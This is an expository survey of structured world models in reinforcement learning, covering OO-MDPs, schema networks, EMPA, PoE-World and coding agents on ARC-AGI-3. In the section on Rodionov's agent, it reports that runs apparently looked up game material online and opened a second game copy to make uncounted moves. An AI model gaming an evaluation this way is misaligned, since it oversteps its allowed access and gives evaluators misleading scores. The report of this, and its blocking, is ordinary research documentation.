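Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, solved part of this problem. In their stochastic OO-MDPs, a condition leads to a probability distribution over effects, and the agent learns the probabilities. Learning them is harder than counting outcomes, because different effects can look the same. In their 5 by 5 maze, the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. If it tries to go north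 from a corner with walls to the north and east and stays put, an observer can't tell whether it hit the north wall or slipped into the east wall.

The algorithm treats the probability of an ambiguous outcome as the sum of the probabilities of the effects that could have caused it. In the corner, the probability of staying put is p(north) + p(east) = 0.9. In a cell with a wall only to the north, it is p(north) = 0.8, so p(east) = 0.1. The agent observes noisy frequencies instead of exact probabilities, so estimating the effect probabilities is a linear regression problem, in which each observation is a vector with a one for every effect that could have caused the outcome.

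The regression must also be able to return "I don't know", so the algorithm keeps a matrix Q that summarizes the vectors observed so far and makes a prediction for a vector x only if the length of Qx is below a threshold. For example, if x is the vector for an unambiguous slip to the west, the length of Qx starts at 1 and falls to 1/(1 + m) after m observations of x and nothing else. Related observations also help, so the agent can predict what will happen in a corner partly from experience elsewhere. In the maze, the algorithm learned much faster than a version that estimated the probabilities separately for each grouping of effects.

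However, Walsh and colleagues gave the agent the conditions and the possible effects. They describe how another KWIK algorithm could learn the conditions if each has a limited number of terms. Learning the possible effects from random outcomes is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They suggest starting with all conceivable effects and using linear programming to keep only a few with nonzero probability, but they did not test this. *An object-oriented representation for efficient reinforcement learning*, the dissertation of Diuk Wasser, first author of the 2008 paper, also presents algorithms for deterministic and stochastic environments, with polynomial bounds on the experience they need.

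### Which box is against the wall?

The original Taxi has only one taxi and one passenger, so it is clear which objects a term refers to. With two passengers, the term "taxi on passenger" may be true for one and false for the other. If it means that the taxi is on at least one passenger, it doesn't determine which passenger a pickup should put in the taxi.

This can make DOORMAX learn a wrong rule in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes around a warehouse. A box can't move east if a wall is directly to its east. Suppose the term "a wall touches a box to the east" is true whenever any box is against such a wall. If the agent then pushes a different box east, that box moves even though the term is true. The agent has also seen boxes move when the term was false, so DOORMAX replaces the term's digit with an asterisk, treats walls as irrelevant, and can then predict that a blocked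 box will move.

Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this by defining terms relative to the object that changes. A deictic name picks out an object by its role in the situation. *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, an earlier attempt to use such names in reinforcement learning, gives the example "the-block-that-I'm-holding". In Sokoban, a deictic rule checks whether a wall touches *this* box to the east, and the agent evaluates that term separately for each box. Deictic terms fall between the original terms, which don't distinguish objects of the same class, and full first-order logic, which can relate any objects to each other but is harder to learn.

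Marom and Rosman adapted DOORMAX to these rules and proved that it still learns efficiently. They also tested zero-shot transfer, in which the agent applies its learned rules to a new task without further training. According to the paper's published NIPS 2018 reviews, rules learned in Taxi carried over to different numbers of passengers, and rules learned on a small Sokoban grid carried over to a larger one. One reviewer found the Sokoban result impressive but objected that the paper did not show how well an agent could plan with the transferred model. Another supported acceptance but doubted that OO-MDPs were practical, because they need "far too much prior domain knowledge" and fail badly when their assumptions are wrong. The gate with two switches is a small example of such a failure. Deictic terms don't remove the need for prior knowledge, since the designer still has to supply both the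 classes and the terms.

### Learning what affects what

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, removed one of these requirements. The designer supplies the classes and attributes but no relations or conditions. The agent learns from data which attributes affect which others and represents this as a causal graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second's next value.

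The usual way to find such a graph is to test every possible arrow. In a battle between two marines and three zerglings in the video game *StarCraft II*, for example, each unit has a health, a position and an action. That gives 15 variables, and the model has to predict ten of them (the healths and positions), so there are 150 possible arrows. With 100 units on each side there are 240,000, and each test also takes more computation.

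Yu and colleagues test arrows between classes instead. An arrow may connect two attributes of the same object, such as a marine's position and its own next position, or attributes of different objects, such as a zergling's action and a marine's next health. With two classes, this leaves 36 possible arrows, regardless of the number of units. The method assumes that objects of a class follow the same transition function and have interchangeable effects on other objects. If two zerglings swapped all their attributes, the probabilities of a marine's next state would stay the same. Yu and colleagues proved that under these assumptions, and if each variable's next value is independent of the others' given the current state and action, the true causal graph always has this class-level form.

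For each class and attribute, the model trains one neural network that can make predictions with any set of arrows removed. To test an arrow, it computes

log [P(actual next value | all inputs) / P(actual next value | all inputs except this one)]

and averages the result over all the objects of the class and all the time steps. If the average is above a small threshold, the input helps with prediction and the arrow stays.

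In Block, an artificial environment, the class-level method took 2.1 seconds to find the graph with two blocks and 2.2 seconds with ten, while a competing method, GRADER, went from under two minutes to nearly two hours. In Mouse, a grid world with food, monsters and traps, the class-level method found the whole graph correctly, while the best competitor was 94.7 percent accurate.

The experiments also separate the benefits of classes from those of the causal graph. The researchers trained a second version of the model that had the same classes but kept every possible arrow in the graph. They added misleading correlations to the Block data and tested both versions from starting states that were unlikely in training. With ten blocks, the two did about equally well on familiar data, with average log-likelihoods of 21.1 and 20.2 (higher is better). From the unfamiliar starting states, the version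 with the learned graph scored 15.6 and the other about −5,400, which means it assigned almost no probability to what actually happened. Sharing what is learned across a class therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning false regularities.

Most of the improvement in planning came from using classes. In Mouse, the agent with the learned graph earned an average return of 80.1 and the agent with every arrow in its graph earned 77.9, while none of the six other models scored above 6.6. From unfamiliar starting states, the same two agents earned 75.1 and 62.2, respectively. The learned graph helped more in a *StarCraft II* mineral-collection task (3.4 against −4.1), where good plans led to states with few minerals left, which were rare in the training data. In a combat task, the agent with every arrow did slightly better. When the researchers changed the numbers of food items, monsters and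 traps in Mouse without retraining, the agent with the learned graph earned 88.8 and the agent with every arrow earned 70.8, but results varied widely between runs.

These models are harder to interpret than DOORMAX's rules. The graph may show that a wall's position affects a taxi's next position, but how it does so is encoded in a neural network. The designer also still has to define the classes. If marines and zerglings were in a single class with too few attributes to tell them apart, the assumption that units in a class are interchangeable could fail. Yu and colleagues offer an extension that learns a hidden description of each object, but it gives up some of the sharing that classes were meant to provide.

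### Where the reward comes from

In an OO-MDP, class-level rules cover only transitions. The reward is a function R(s, a) of the whole state and the action, and DOORMAX does not learn it from conditions and effects. The terms used to describe Taxi could express a reward rule such as "a reward for a drop-off if the passenger is in the taxi and the taxi is on the destination", but the definition of an OO-MDP does not require one. Guestrin and colleagues defined rewards by class, but wrote them by hand.

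The later work does not add class-level rewards either. Yu and colleagues give their planner a reward function, and Walsh and colleagues give the agent one in their stochastic OO-MDPs. Walsh and colleagues do learn rewards in factored MDPs, where the total reward is a sum of terms that each depend on a few variables. The agent sees only the total and uses regression to estimate the terms, which belong to particular variables instead of classes. The rules that DOORMAX learns in Taxi therefore describe how a passenger gets in and out of the taxi, but they don't include the agent's goal of delivering the passenger.

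## Schema networks: reusable causes and planning backward from a goal

Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the California company Vicarious introduced schema networks in *Schema Networks* (2017). They borrowed the word "schema" from a 1991 book by Gary Drescher, and *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) includes their work in its review of constructivist AI. A schema network learns by acting, as DOORMAX does, but it can store several separate causes of one effect, and it plans backward from a reward to the actions that produce it. It predicts rewards with the same kind of rule that it uses for movements and collisions, so an observer can look for the agent's goal among its learned rules. The main test was *Breakout*, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

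### Preconditions, causes and persistence

A schema network represents the world as a list of entities. All entities have the same attributes, each either true or false. Object types such as ball and brick are also attributes, rather than classes as in an OO-MDP, and a rule covers a type of object by including that attribute among its conditions.

A schema predicts that one attribute will be true at the next time step, or that a reward will arrive, if all its preconditions are true now. An action can be one of the preconditions. Kansky and colleagues call the type template an ungrounded schema. In simplified form, the template for a ball hitting a brick from below is

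ball(x, t) AND movingUp(x, t) AND brick(y, t) AND directlyAbove(y, x, t) → movingDown(x, t + 1).

If the right-hand side is reward(t + 1) instead, the same preconditions give a schema for scoring a point. Grounding the template for one ball, 40 bricks and a 20-step plan would give 800 schemas from one stored rule.

The designer of Taxi had to supply relations such as touchE(taxi, wall). A schema network instead receives the attributes of each entity and of its neighbors within a fixed radius, and learns which neighbors matter. It therefore can't learn a direct effect of something outside that radius. A precondition also can't require an attribute to be false, so a rule about moving into empty space needs "empty" as a separate attribute. *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov, 2020) includes this attribute in its independent version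 of the model.

If several schemas predict the same attribute, the network combines them with OR. For variables v₁ to vₙ, the two operations are

AND = Π P(vᵢ = 1) and OR = 1 − Π (1 − P(vᵢ = 1)).

A ball may turn downward because it hit a brick or because it hit the ceiling, and a schema network learns a separate schema for each cause. In the same way, it can learn one schema per switch for the gate that opens if either of two switches is on, a case DOORMAX could get wrong.

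Separate causes also allow "explaining away", in which evidence for one cause of an event makes another less likely. Suppose each switch is on with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The gate is then open with probability 0.19. Seeing only that the gate is open raises the probability that the first switch is on to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Then learning that the second switch is on brings that probability back to 0.1, because the second switch accounts for the open gate. The *Breakout* experiments don't test this kind of inference, since the agent sees every attribute with certainty.

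The network also needs a rule for when nothing happens. With only an OR over causes, an entity that no schema moved would have no position at the next step. Kansky and colleagues therefore add a self-transition for each position attribute s:

Λ = AND(NOT φ₁, …, NOT φₖ, s).

Here φ₁ to φₖ are the grounded schemas that would move the entity from its current position. If none of them is active, the entity stays where it is.

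### Learning the simplest rule without false alarms

To learn schemas for an attribute, the program builds a table X with a row for each entity at each time step. The row lists the attributes of the entity and its neighbors, and a separate column y records whether the attribute was true one step later. Ideally, the program would minimize

(1/D) |y − f_W(X)|₁ + C |W|₁,

where D is the number of rows, W marks the preconditions of every schema, and f_W(X) is the resulting prediction. The first term is the share of wrong predictions and the second is the total number of preconditions, with C setting the price of each. This problem is NP-hard, so the program adds schemas one at a time:

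1. It picks a case in which the attribute became true but no existing schema predicted it.
2. It looks for preconditions that hold in this case and in as many other positive cases as possible, but never all hold together in a negative case.
3. It removes every precondition that it can drop without causing a false alarm or losing a case it already covers.
4. It adds the schema and starts again, until it reaches a preset limit.

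Steps 2 and 3 are linear programs that let each precondition have a weight between 0 and 1 instead of being either included or excluded, which makes the search much easier. In practice, the weights usually come out as exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose the program is learning when a brick brings a reward, and has seen four cases:

| Case | Ball below | Red brick | Blue brick | Action "left" | Another brick alongside | Reward |
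|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program starts from case 1. The schema must require the ball to avoid a false alarm in case 3, and a red brick to avoid one in case 4. Requiring "left" would make it miss case 2. Requiring another brick alongside would do no harm in step 2, but step 3 removes that condition as unnecessary. The result is "ball below AND red brick → reward". Without case 4, the program would have dropped the color too.

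A simple rule that fits all the data can still be wrong about causes. Yu and colleagues note that no theory guarantees that preferring fewer inputs leads to the true causal structure. Gorodetskiy and colleagues' program learned some schemas that depended on actions that merely happened to coincide with the effect. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar error in a program that searches for short equations to predict how the values in an Atari game's memory change. In *Pong*, the program learned the rule that the opponent's paddle and the ball have the same vertical speed, which is nearly always true. The true rule, in which the paddle moves toward the ball's height, is more complicated. The researchers propose changing the ball's speed directly to see whether the learned rule still holds. An agent that can only press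 the game's buttons has fewer ways to tell the two rules apart.

The method also requires a deterministic environment. If the same attributes lead to a reward on one occasion but not on another, any schema that predicts the reward on the first will wrongly predict it on the second. Kansky and colleagues remove such contradictions from the data before learning.

### From a reward back to an action

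The planner grounds all the schemas over a fixed number of future steps, which produces a large graph of causes and effects. It then works through the graph in both directions.

The planner first works forward from the present, marking every attribute and reward that might be reachable. It uses max-product belief propagation, an algorithm that passes messages between connected variables to find which values are possible. The result can be too optimistic. If an entity could move to either A or B, the forward pass may mark both positions as reachable, and then also mark a reward that requires the entity to be in both at once.

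The planner next picks the earliest positive reward marked as reachable, fixes its value as true, and works backward through what would cause it. Suppose that reward is a point at step 12. One of its schemas requires the ball to be just below a brick at step 11. To get there, the ball must bounce off the paddle at step 5, so the paddle must be under the ball by then, and the schemas for the paddle require the action "left" at steps 1, 2 and 3. If the trace needs two different actions at the same step, the planner backs up and tries another cause. If it finds no consistent set of actions, it moves on to the next reward. Once it has a plan for a positive reward, it tries to rule out as many negative rewards as it can while keeping the plan. The agent then carries out the actions and plans again.

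Gorodetskiy and colleagues give a more explicit version of the backward search. To make an attribute true at a given step, their planner first checks whether it would stay true by itself, then whether a schema that requires no action would produce it, and only then uses an action. This saves actions for the parts of the plan that need them.

The agent can pursue only rewards that fall within its planner's fixed look-ahead. Gorodetskiy and colleagues' agent sometimes cleared a path through the bricks to the top wall and then stalled with bricks remaining, because the next reward was too far away.

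### New layouts of *Breakout*

Kansky and colleagues compared schema networks with A3C, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy in many copies of a game at once and doesn't use a world model. After training, both agents played four variations of the game without further learning. In Offset Paddle, the paddle sits a few pixels higher. In Middle Wall, an extra wall blocks part of the way to the bricks. In Random Target, a group of bricks disappears when hit and reappears somewhere else. Juggling has no bricks and three balls to keep in the air, so the best possible score is 0.

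| Average score per episode | Offset Paddle | Middle Wall | Random Target | Juggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | 0.60 | 9.55 | 6.83 | −39.35 |
| A3C, image and entities | 11.10 | 8.00 | 6.88 | −17.52 |
| Schema network | 41.42 | 35.22 | 21.38 | −0.11 |

The schema network scored 36.33 on standard *Breakout*, so moving the paddle or adding a wall lowered its score little or not at all. Information about entities helped A3C in Offset Paddle and Juggling but made almost no difference in the other two. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested Progressive Networks, which learn each new task with a fresh network that can reuse features from the old ones. After 100,000 frames of standard *Breakout*, a Progressive Network still needed a lot of training on Middle Wall, whereas the schema network needed none.

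The gaps in the table are large, but the agents trained differently. A3C trained on 200,000 frames of standard *Breakout*, and the schema network trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version called Mini Breakout. This seems to favor A3C, which saw more data on a layout closer to the tests. The table also averages only the best two of A3C's five training runs, but all five for the schema network. But 200,000 frames is very little for deep reinforcement learning, and the table has no A3C score for standard *Breakout*, so it doesn't show how much A3C's score fell when the layout changed.

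Later work suggests that more training helps such agents but doesn't solve the problem. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, trained an agent without a world model for 200 million steps on the default version of *Breakout*, then tested it on the game's other 23 built-in variants, some with a smaller paddle or invisible bricks. It transferred surprisingly well and beat agents trained from scratch on a few variants, but it usually did worse than those agents. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered Atari games after 200 million frames of training. Even the best pixel-based agent lost more than half its performance on ten of the 15 games, while human players improved on 13.

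The supplied entities are a more serious limitation. A program specific to the game gave the schema network a separate entity for every pixel of every object, each labeled as one of 53 parts (30 for the paddle, 21 for bricks, and one each for walls and the ball). A3C with entities got labels for shapes and for the parts of the paddle, but it still had to learn that the same rule could apply in different places, an assumption built into schema networks. The experiment therefore shows how useful this assumption is when the entities are correct, but not how well the method would work with entities found by a vision system. Pruthi, González and colleagues (2020), in *Structure Mapping for Transferability of Causal Models*, also object that true-or-false attributes make learning computationally difficult when objects have many properties, and propose a method that can use continuous values.

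Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, cited the *Breakout* results as evidence that deep reinforcement learning doesn't acquire concepts such as "wall", but added that schema networks apparently lacked the generality of DeepMind's Atari system, which had learned many games. Vicarious had already reported results on two more games in *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017). For a version of *Space Invaders*, Vicarious added schemas that create and delete entities, such as bullets, filtered out unpredictable events during learning, and replaced backward planning with a forward tree search. On the original game, the schema network scored 46.5 out of 50 and A3C scored 44.2. With the bunkers 3 percent higher, the scores were 45.4 and 34.5. With a single alien, they were 9.7 and 6.9, but random play scored 7.5, so that variation is a weak test of either agent. In Sokoban, a schema network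 trained on small levels solved larger and harder ones, but Vicarious gave only examples, not a success rate.

Gorodetskiy and colleagues provide some independent support. Their program learned one set of schemas to predict which attributes would appear and another to predict which would disappear. After training on *Breakout* with one ball, it earned a similar average score with two balls, without further training. It also learned the original game in far fewer steps than DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. But their program, too, was given the type of object at every pixel, and their *Breakout* had no randomness.

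### Reading the goal from a reward schema

If an agent has learned "ball below AND red brick → reward", an observer can read the color and the event from the rule, and a designer could redirect the agent by changing the color. Vicarious emphasizes that people can examine each schema and understand what it implies.

Reading an agent's whole goal from its schemas is harder. In the *Breakout* experiments each pixel has only one part label, so a rule about bricks in general may need separate schemas for different parts of a brick. Gorodetskiy and colleagues allowed up to 500 schemas for each attribute they predicted. The schemas also leave out how the agent chooses between rewards, so an observer would have to look at the planner to find this out. Kansky and colleagues' planner takes the earliest positive reward it can reach, so it may go for one point now even if waiting would bring several.

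Kansky and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned what causes rewards. They trained a schema network and A3C on a version of Mini Breakout in which bricks of six colors earned a point and bricks of two colors lost one. The bad bricks appeared in random positions during training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The schema network averaged 5.77 points, A3C with entities 1.55 and A3C with images alone −3.80. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because both methods trained on the same version for 200,000 frames, and both had stopped improving by then. But the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 4.30 for the schema network and 6.41 for A3C with entities.

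The researchers conclude that the schema network had learned which colors bring rewards and preferred the good side, while A3C had no preference. The schema network's score suggests that it could use the colors in an arrangement it had not seen. A3C's low score is harder to interpret, because hitting the good bricks requires both telling the colors apart and aiming the ball. An agent that knew the colors but aimed badly could also score close to zero.

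The test also doesn't show that a schema network would learn the intended goal from ambiguous training. The bad bricks were in random positions during training, so color was the only reliable guide to reward. A test of goal misgeneralization would put the good bricks on the left throughout training and move them to the right afterwards. If "on the left" were an available attribute, "left brick" and "red brick" would both predict the reward without false alarms, and preferring the simplest schema would not determine which one the agent learned. An observer could at least read the learned schema and notice the mistake before the bricks moved.

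If someone repainted the red bricks green, hitting them might still earn points, but the schema for red bricks would no longer apply. Pruthi and colleagues propose matching objects by what they do instead of how they look. In their grid world, an agent must collect every key before opening any lock. The keys and locks later change color. When the old model makes a wrong prediction about an object, the agent looks for a familiar object that would have behaved the same way and treats the two as the same kind. In their experiments, an agent learned a model of the original grid, and planning with it sped up learning there, but they had not yet finished testing the matching step.

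## World models written as programs

A schema predicts one attribute or a reward from a fixed list of true-or-false conditions. Unlike a schema, a program can count the enemies left on a level or calculate where a jump will end. A planner can also run the program as a simulator, and a person can read it. Finding the right program is difficult because there are an enormous number of candidates. One approach is to search through programs written in a small language that can only describe games. A newer approach is to have a language model write ordinary Python.

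### EMPA learns the rules and the goal

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the first approach. Their agent is called EMPA, for Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, and it describes each game in part of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A description includes:

- object classes, with properties such as whether their members move by themselves, how fast and in which directions
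- interaction rules, which give the result when objects of two classes touch (one may push, destroy or pick up the other, for example)
- termination conditions, which determine when the player wins or loses.

For the grid game with keys and a door, the interaction rules would include "a wall stops the agent" and "the agent picks up a key". Each rule is a type template for a pair of classes. DOORMAX also learned rules of this kind, but it did not learn the agent's goal. EMPA learns both, and it expresses the goal in terms of the same classes.

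EMPA receives a list of objects, their locations and the contacts between them, so it doesn't have to interpret pixels. It still has a lot to learn. With only ten classes, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA compares them using Bayes' rule,

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ),

where θ is a description, s and a are the states and actions so far, and p(θ) is the description's probability before any play. At each time step, the likelihood p(s | θ, a) gains three factors. They measure how well the classes predict the objects, how well the interaction rules predict the contacts, and how well the termination conditions predict wins and losses.

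Suppose the agent picks up the only key on a level and the game continues. If the win condition were "no keys are left", the level would have ended, so every description containing that condition loses nearly all its probability. If the agent then touches the only door and wins, "touch a door" and "touch every door" both fit. The agent needs a level with two doors to tell them apart.

In EMPA's model, the most informative event is always a contact between two classes that it has not yet seen touch, so it sets these contacts as goals and plans how to bring them about. In the game *Bait*, for example, the player must push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. An agent acting at random will rarely complete that sequence. A game with ten classes has only 45 pairs of classes to test, however many boxes and holes a level has.

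EMPA plans by using its most probable description of the game as a simulator and searching through the simulated futures. The planner adds extra reward for reaching subgoals and for getting closer to them. It searches further ahead when the game is stable than when it is changing quickly.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people and two deep Q-networks, DDQN and Rainbow, on 90 games. They measured learning efficiency as

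κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

In *Bait*, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two and never won the others. Efficiency here is the fraction of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step. Using 1,000 steps for EMPA, its score is 0.005 and DDQN's is 0.0000032, a difference of about 1,600 times. Across the 90 games, EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 and exceeded it on roughly two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and Rainbow did no better on average.

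This gap mainly shows the value of background knowledge, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, when a deep Q-network is still exploring at random. EMPA starts with objects, classes and concepts such as pushing. The games of the General Video Game AI competition, which supplied or inspired the 90 test games, are also written in VGDL, so EMPA's search space probably contained a correct or nearly correct model of most of the test games. But classes alone were not enough. With mostly random exploration in place of its planned exploration, EMPA failed badly on games that require a long sequence of steps before the first win.

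### Many small programs instead of one

WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, has a language model write its world model as a single Python program. If the program's predictions don't match what happened, the language model repairs it. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach struggles beyond simple grid worlds because it has to find one large program that covers everything. Their system, PoE-World, combines hundreds of small programs, or "experts". One expert might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2.

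The model multiplies the experts' predictions:

p(oₜ₊₁ | history) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(oₜ₊₁ | history)^θᵢ.

Here oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, the history contains all observations and actions so far, and θᵢ is the weight of expert i. The model learns in a loop:

1. A language model reads short stretches of play and writes small, deterministic Python programs.
2. The system converts each program into a probability distribution that peaks at the value the program predicts. If a program doesn't set an attribute, every value of that attribute is equally likely, so the program has no effect on it.
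3. An optimizer adjusts the weights to make the recorded play as probable as possible.
4. The system deletes experts whose weights fall below a threshold, and repeats the process when the agent has gathered more experience.

Suppose the player presses left while standing against a wall, and the possible velocities are −2, 0 and 2. Two experts predict the velocity, and neither program refers to the other. The expert for pressing left gives the velocities probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the expert for walls gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If both experts have a weight of 1, the model assigns 47 percent each to moving left and standing still. If players in the recorded play always stop at walls, the optimizer will raise the wall expert's weight. At a weight of 3, the probability of standing still is 98 percent.

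PoE-World keeps the calculation manageable by predicting each attribute of each object separately, as if the attributes were independent given the history. It also learns hard constraints that rule out impossible results, such as a player sinking into the ground.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game in which the agent scores nothing until it reaches a key. Each world model started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, and the demonstration for *Montezuma's Revenge* never reached the key. The researchers also created a rearranged version of each game, for which they provided no demonstrations. *Pong-Alt* has three balls and three opponents, and *Montezuma's Revenge-Alt* has a new map with more enemies and ladders.

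| Average score | *Pong* | *Pong-Alt* | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Montezuma's Revenge-Alt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World was the only method to reach the key, and it did so on both maps. Its score hardly fell in *Pong-Alt*, as one would hope from rules that apply to any ball or opponent. But it still loses at *Pong* with a score of −12.33, or about 21 to 9 in a game that ends at 21 points, while PPO wins comfortably after 20 million steps. PoE-World and WorldCoder could also practice for up to 3,000 steps before the evaluation, so it's unclear from the scores exactly how much of their performance came from the original games.

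PoE-World also depends on a lot of supplied information. It gets its objects from OCAtari instead of reading pixels. OCAtari made so many mistakes that the researchers had to patch it by hand for each game, so they tested only two. The planner also receives the reward function, so the learned programs describe what skulls and ladders do but not the agent's goal.

OneLife, a 2025 system by Khan, Prasad and colleagues, builds its world model from small programs called laws, each with an explicit precondition and an effect. Only the laws whose preconditions hold contribute to a prediction and are updated from its result. The researchers tested it on an object-based version of the survival game *Crafter*, where the agent had a single life to gather experience and no reward to guide it.

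### Games without instructions

EMPA and PoE-World start with a list of objects. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, provides no such list. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colors and a set of legal actions. It must work out which cells form objects, what the actions do and how to win. Later levels often add new objects and rules.

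The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level that the agent completes, it compares the agent's number of actions with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. It then combines the level scores into a score for each game and averages the game scores. An agent that completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline scores 100 percent. Exploratory moves count as actions, so an agent that experiments carelessly scores badly even if it eventually wins. The foundation has published 25 of the games as an easier demonstration set and keeps the others for testing.

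The best verified score on the foundation's semi-private games at launch was only 0.51 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes three common failures: models observed an action's effect without inferring a general rule, mistook the game for a familiar one, or beat a level without learning anything useful for the next. All three suggest that the agents needed a better world model, or at least a better way to update one.

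### Rodionov's coding agent and its ablation

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) presents an agent in which a language model maintains a Python program that represents its current theory of the game. The program has to reconstruct the state from the screen, predict the effect of each action, draw the resulting screen and plan. A separate verifier replays all the recorded actions in the program and reports any cell that doesn't match. A plan executor compares each prediction with the real game during play and stops as soon as one is wrong. Between stretches of play, the language model is prompted to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules.

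With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 percent. With the older GPT-5.4, it solved eight and scored 41.29 percent. Rodionov had to discard some earlier results because in one run the agent appears to have identified the game and downloaded material about it from the web, and in another it seems to have opened a second copy of the game to try moves without having them counted. The final version blocked both routes.

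This design combined several ideas, so it was unclear which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent:

- The text version keeps a written description of the game.
- The code version must also keep a runnable model and planning code, in any form.
- The simplification version adds regular prompts to make the code simpler and more general.
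- The verification version adds a fixed program structure and tools that check the model against everything the agent has seen.

All four versions could run Python at any time, so the text version could write a short script to solve a particular puzzle, but it didn't have to maintain a simulator. Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort.

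| Average RHAE (percent) | Text | Code | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The choice of language model made the biggest difference. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added about 24 points at either level of effort, averaged over the four versions. Requiring a runnable model changed the score by between −7.7 and +4.1 points, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score both times. The verification version always scored highest, but it used roughly two to three times the computation of the text version, and it sometimes beat the second-best version by less than two points. With only one run per game, small differences like these could be due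 to chance. In one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 scored 85.93 at the lower effort setting but 4.76 at extra-high.

Rodionov then tried the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol with updated text and verification versions. At maximum effort, both completed all 183 levels. The text version scored 95.97 percent using 10,111 actions, and the verification version scored 98.77 percent using 7,758. The human baselines total 17,135 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so it may have seen some of them in training, which could have raised both scores. The result still shows that an agent can finish these games efficiently without having to maintain a simulator.

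These experiments provide little evidence about object types. The simplification prompts called for shared rules, which encourages something like a type template, but an agent could organize its Python however it liked. A program with one function that handles all keys and a program with a separate case for each key would both count as executable world models.

### OPINE-World checks its own types

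*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) tested types more directly. The system keeps a Python world model, notes in English and a table of statistics about object types. It writes its own code to extract objects from the screen and assign them types, which it treats as provisional. If the Python model can't reproduce everything the agent has seen, a language model has to repair it before the agent can use it to plan for a reward.

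The statistics help the system notice when its types or conditions are inadequate. Each entry in the table, j, covers one type of object, one action and one context, such as the types of the neighboring objects. The system counts how often each effect occurred and calculates

q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n) and η = H(q) / log m,

where C(e) is the count for effect e, n is the number of observations in the entry, m is the number of different effects and H is entropy, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are. The value η runs from near 0, when one effect is almost certain, to 1, when all are equally likely. The researchers' records call its average over the whole table, weighted by n, "ontology error".

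In one of their examples, a player tries to move right ten times, moves six times and stays put four times. With two possible effects, η is 0.98. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so the mixture suggests that the model is missing a distinction. Splitting the entry by whether there is a wall on the right puts all six moves in one group and all four failures in the other. The weighted average of η drops to 0.59. It doesn't reach zero because there are so few observations, but it would keep falling if the pattern held over more attempts.

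A high η can also mean that the type is wrong. If the system had put movable blocks and fixed walls in one type, pushing an object of that type would sometimes work and sometimes fail. Missing conditions, hidden state and object-tracking errors can produce the same mixed results, so the system tries possible splits and checks the revised program against the record. In a game with real randomness, it could keep looking for a distinction that doesn't exist.

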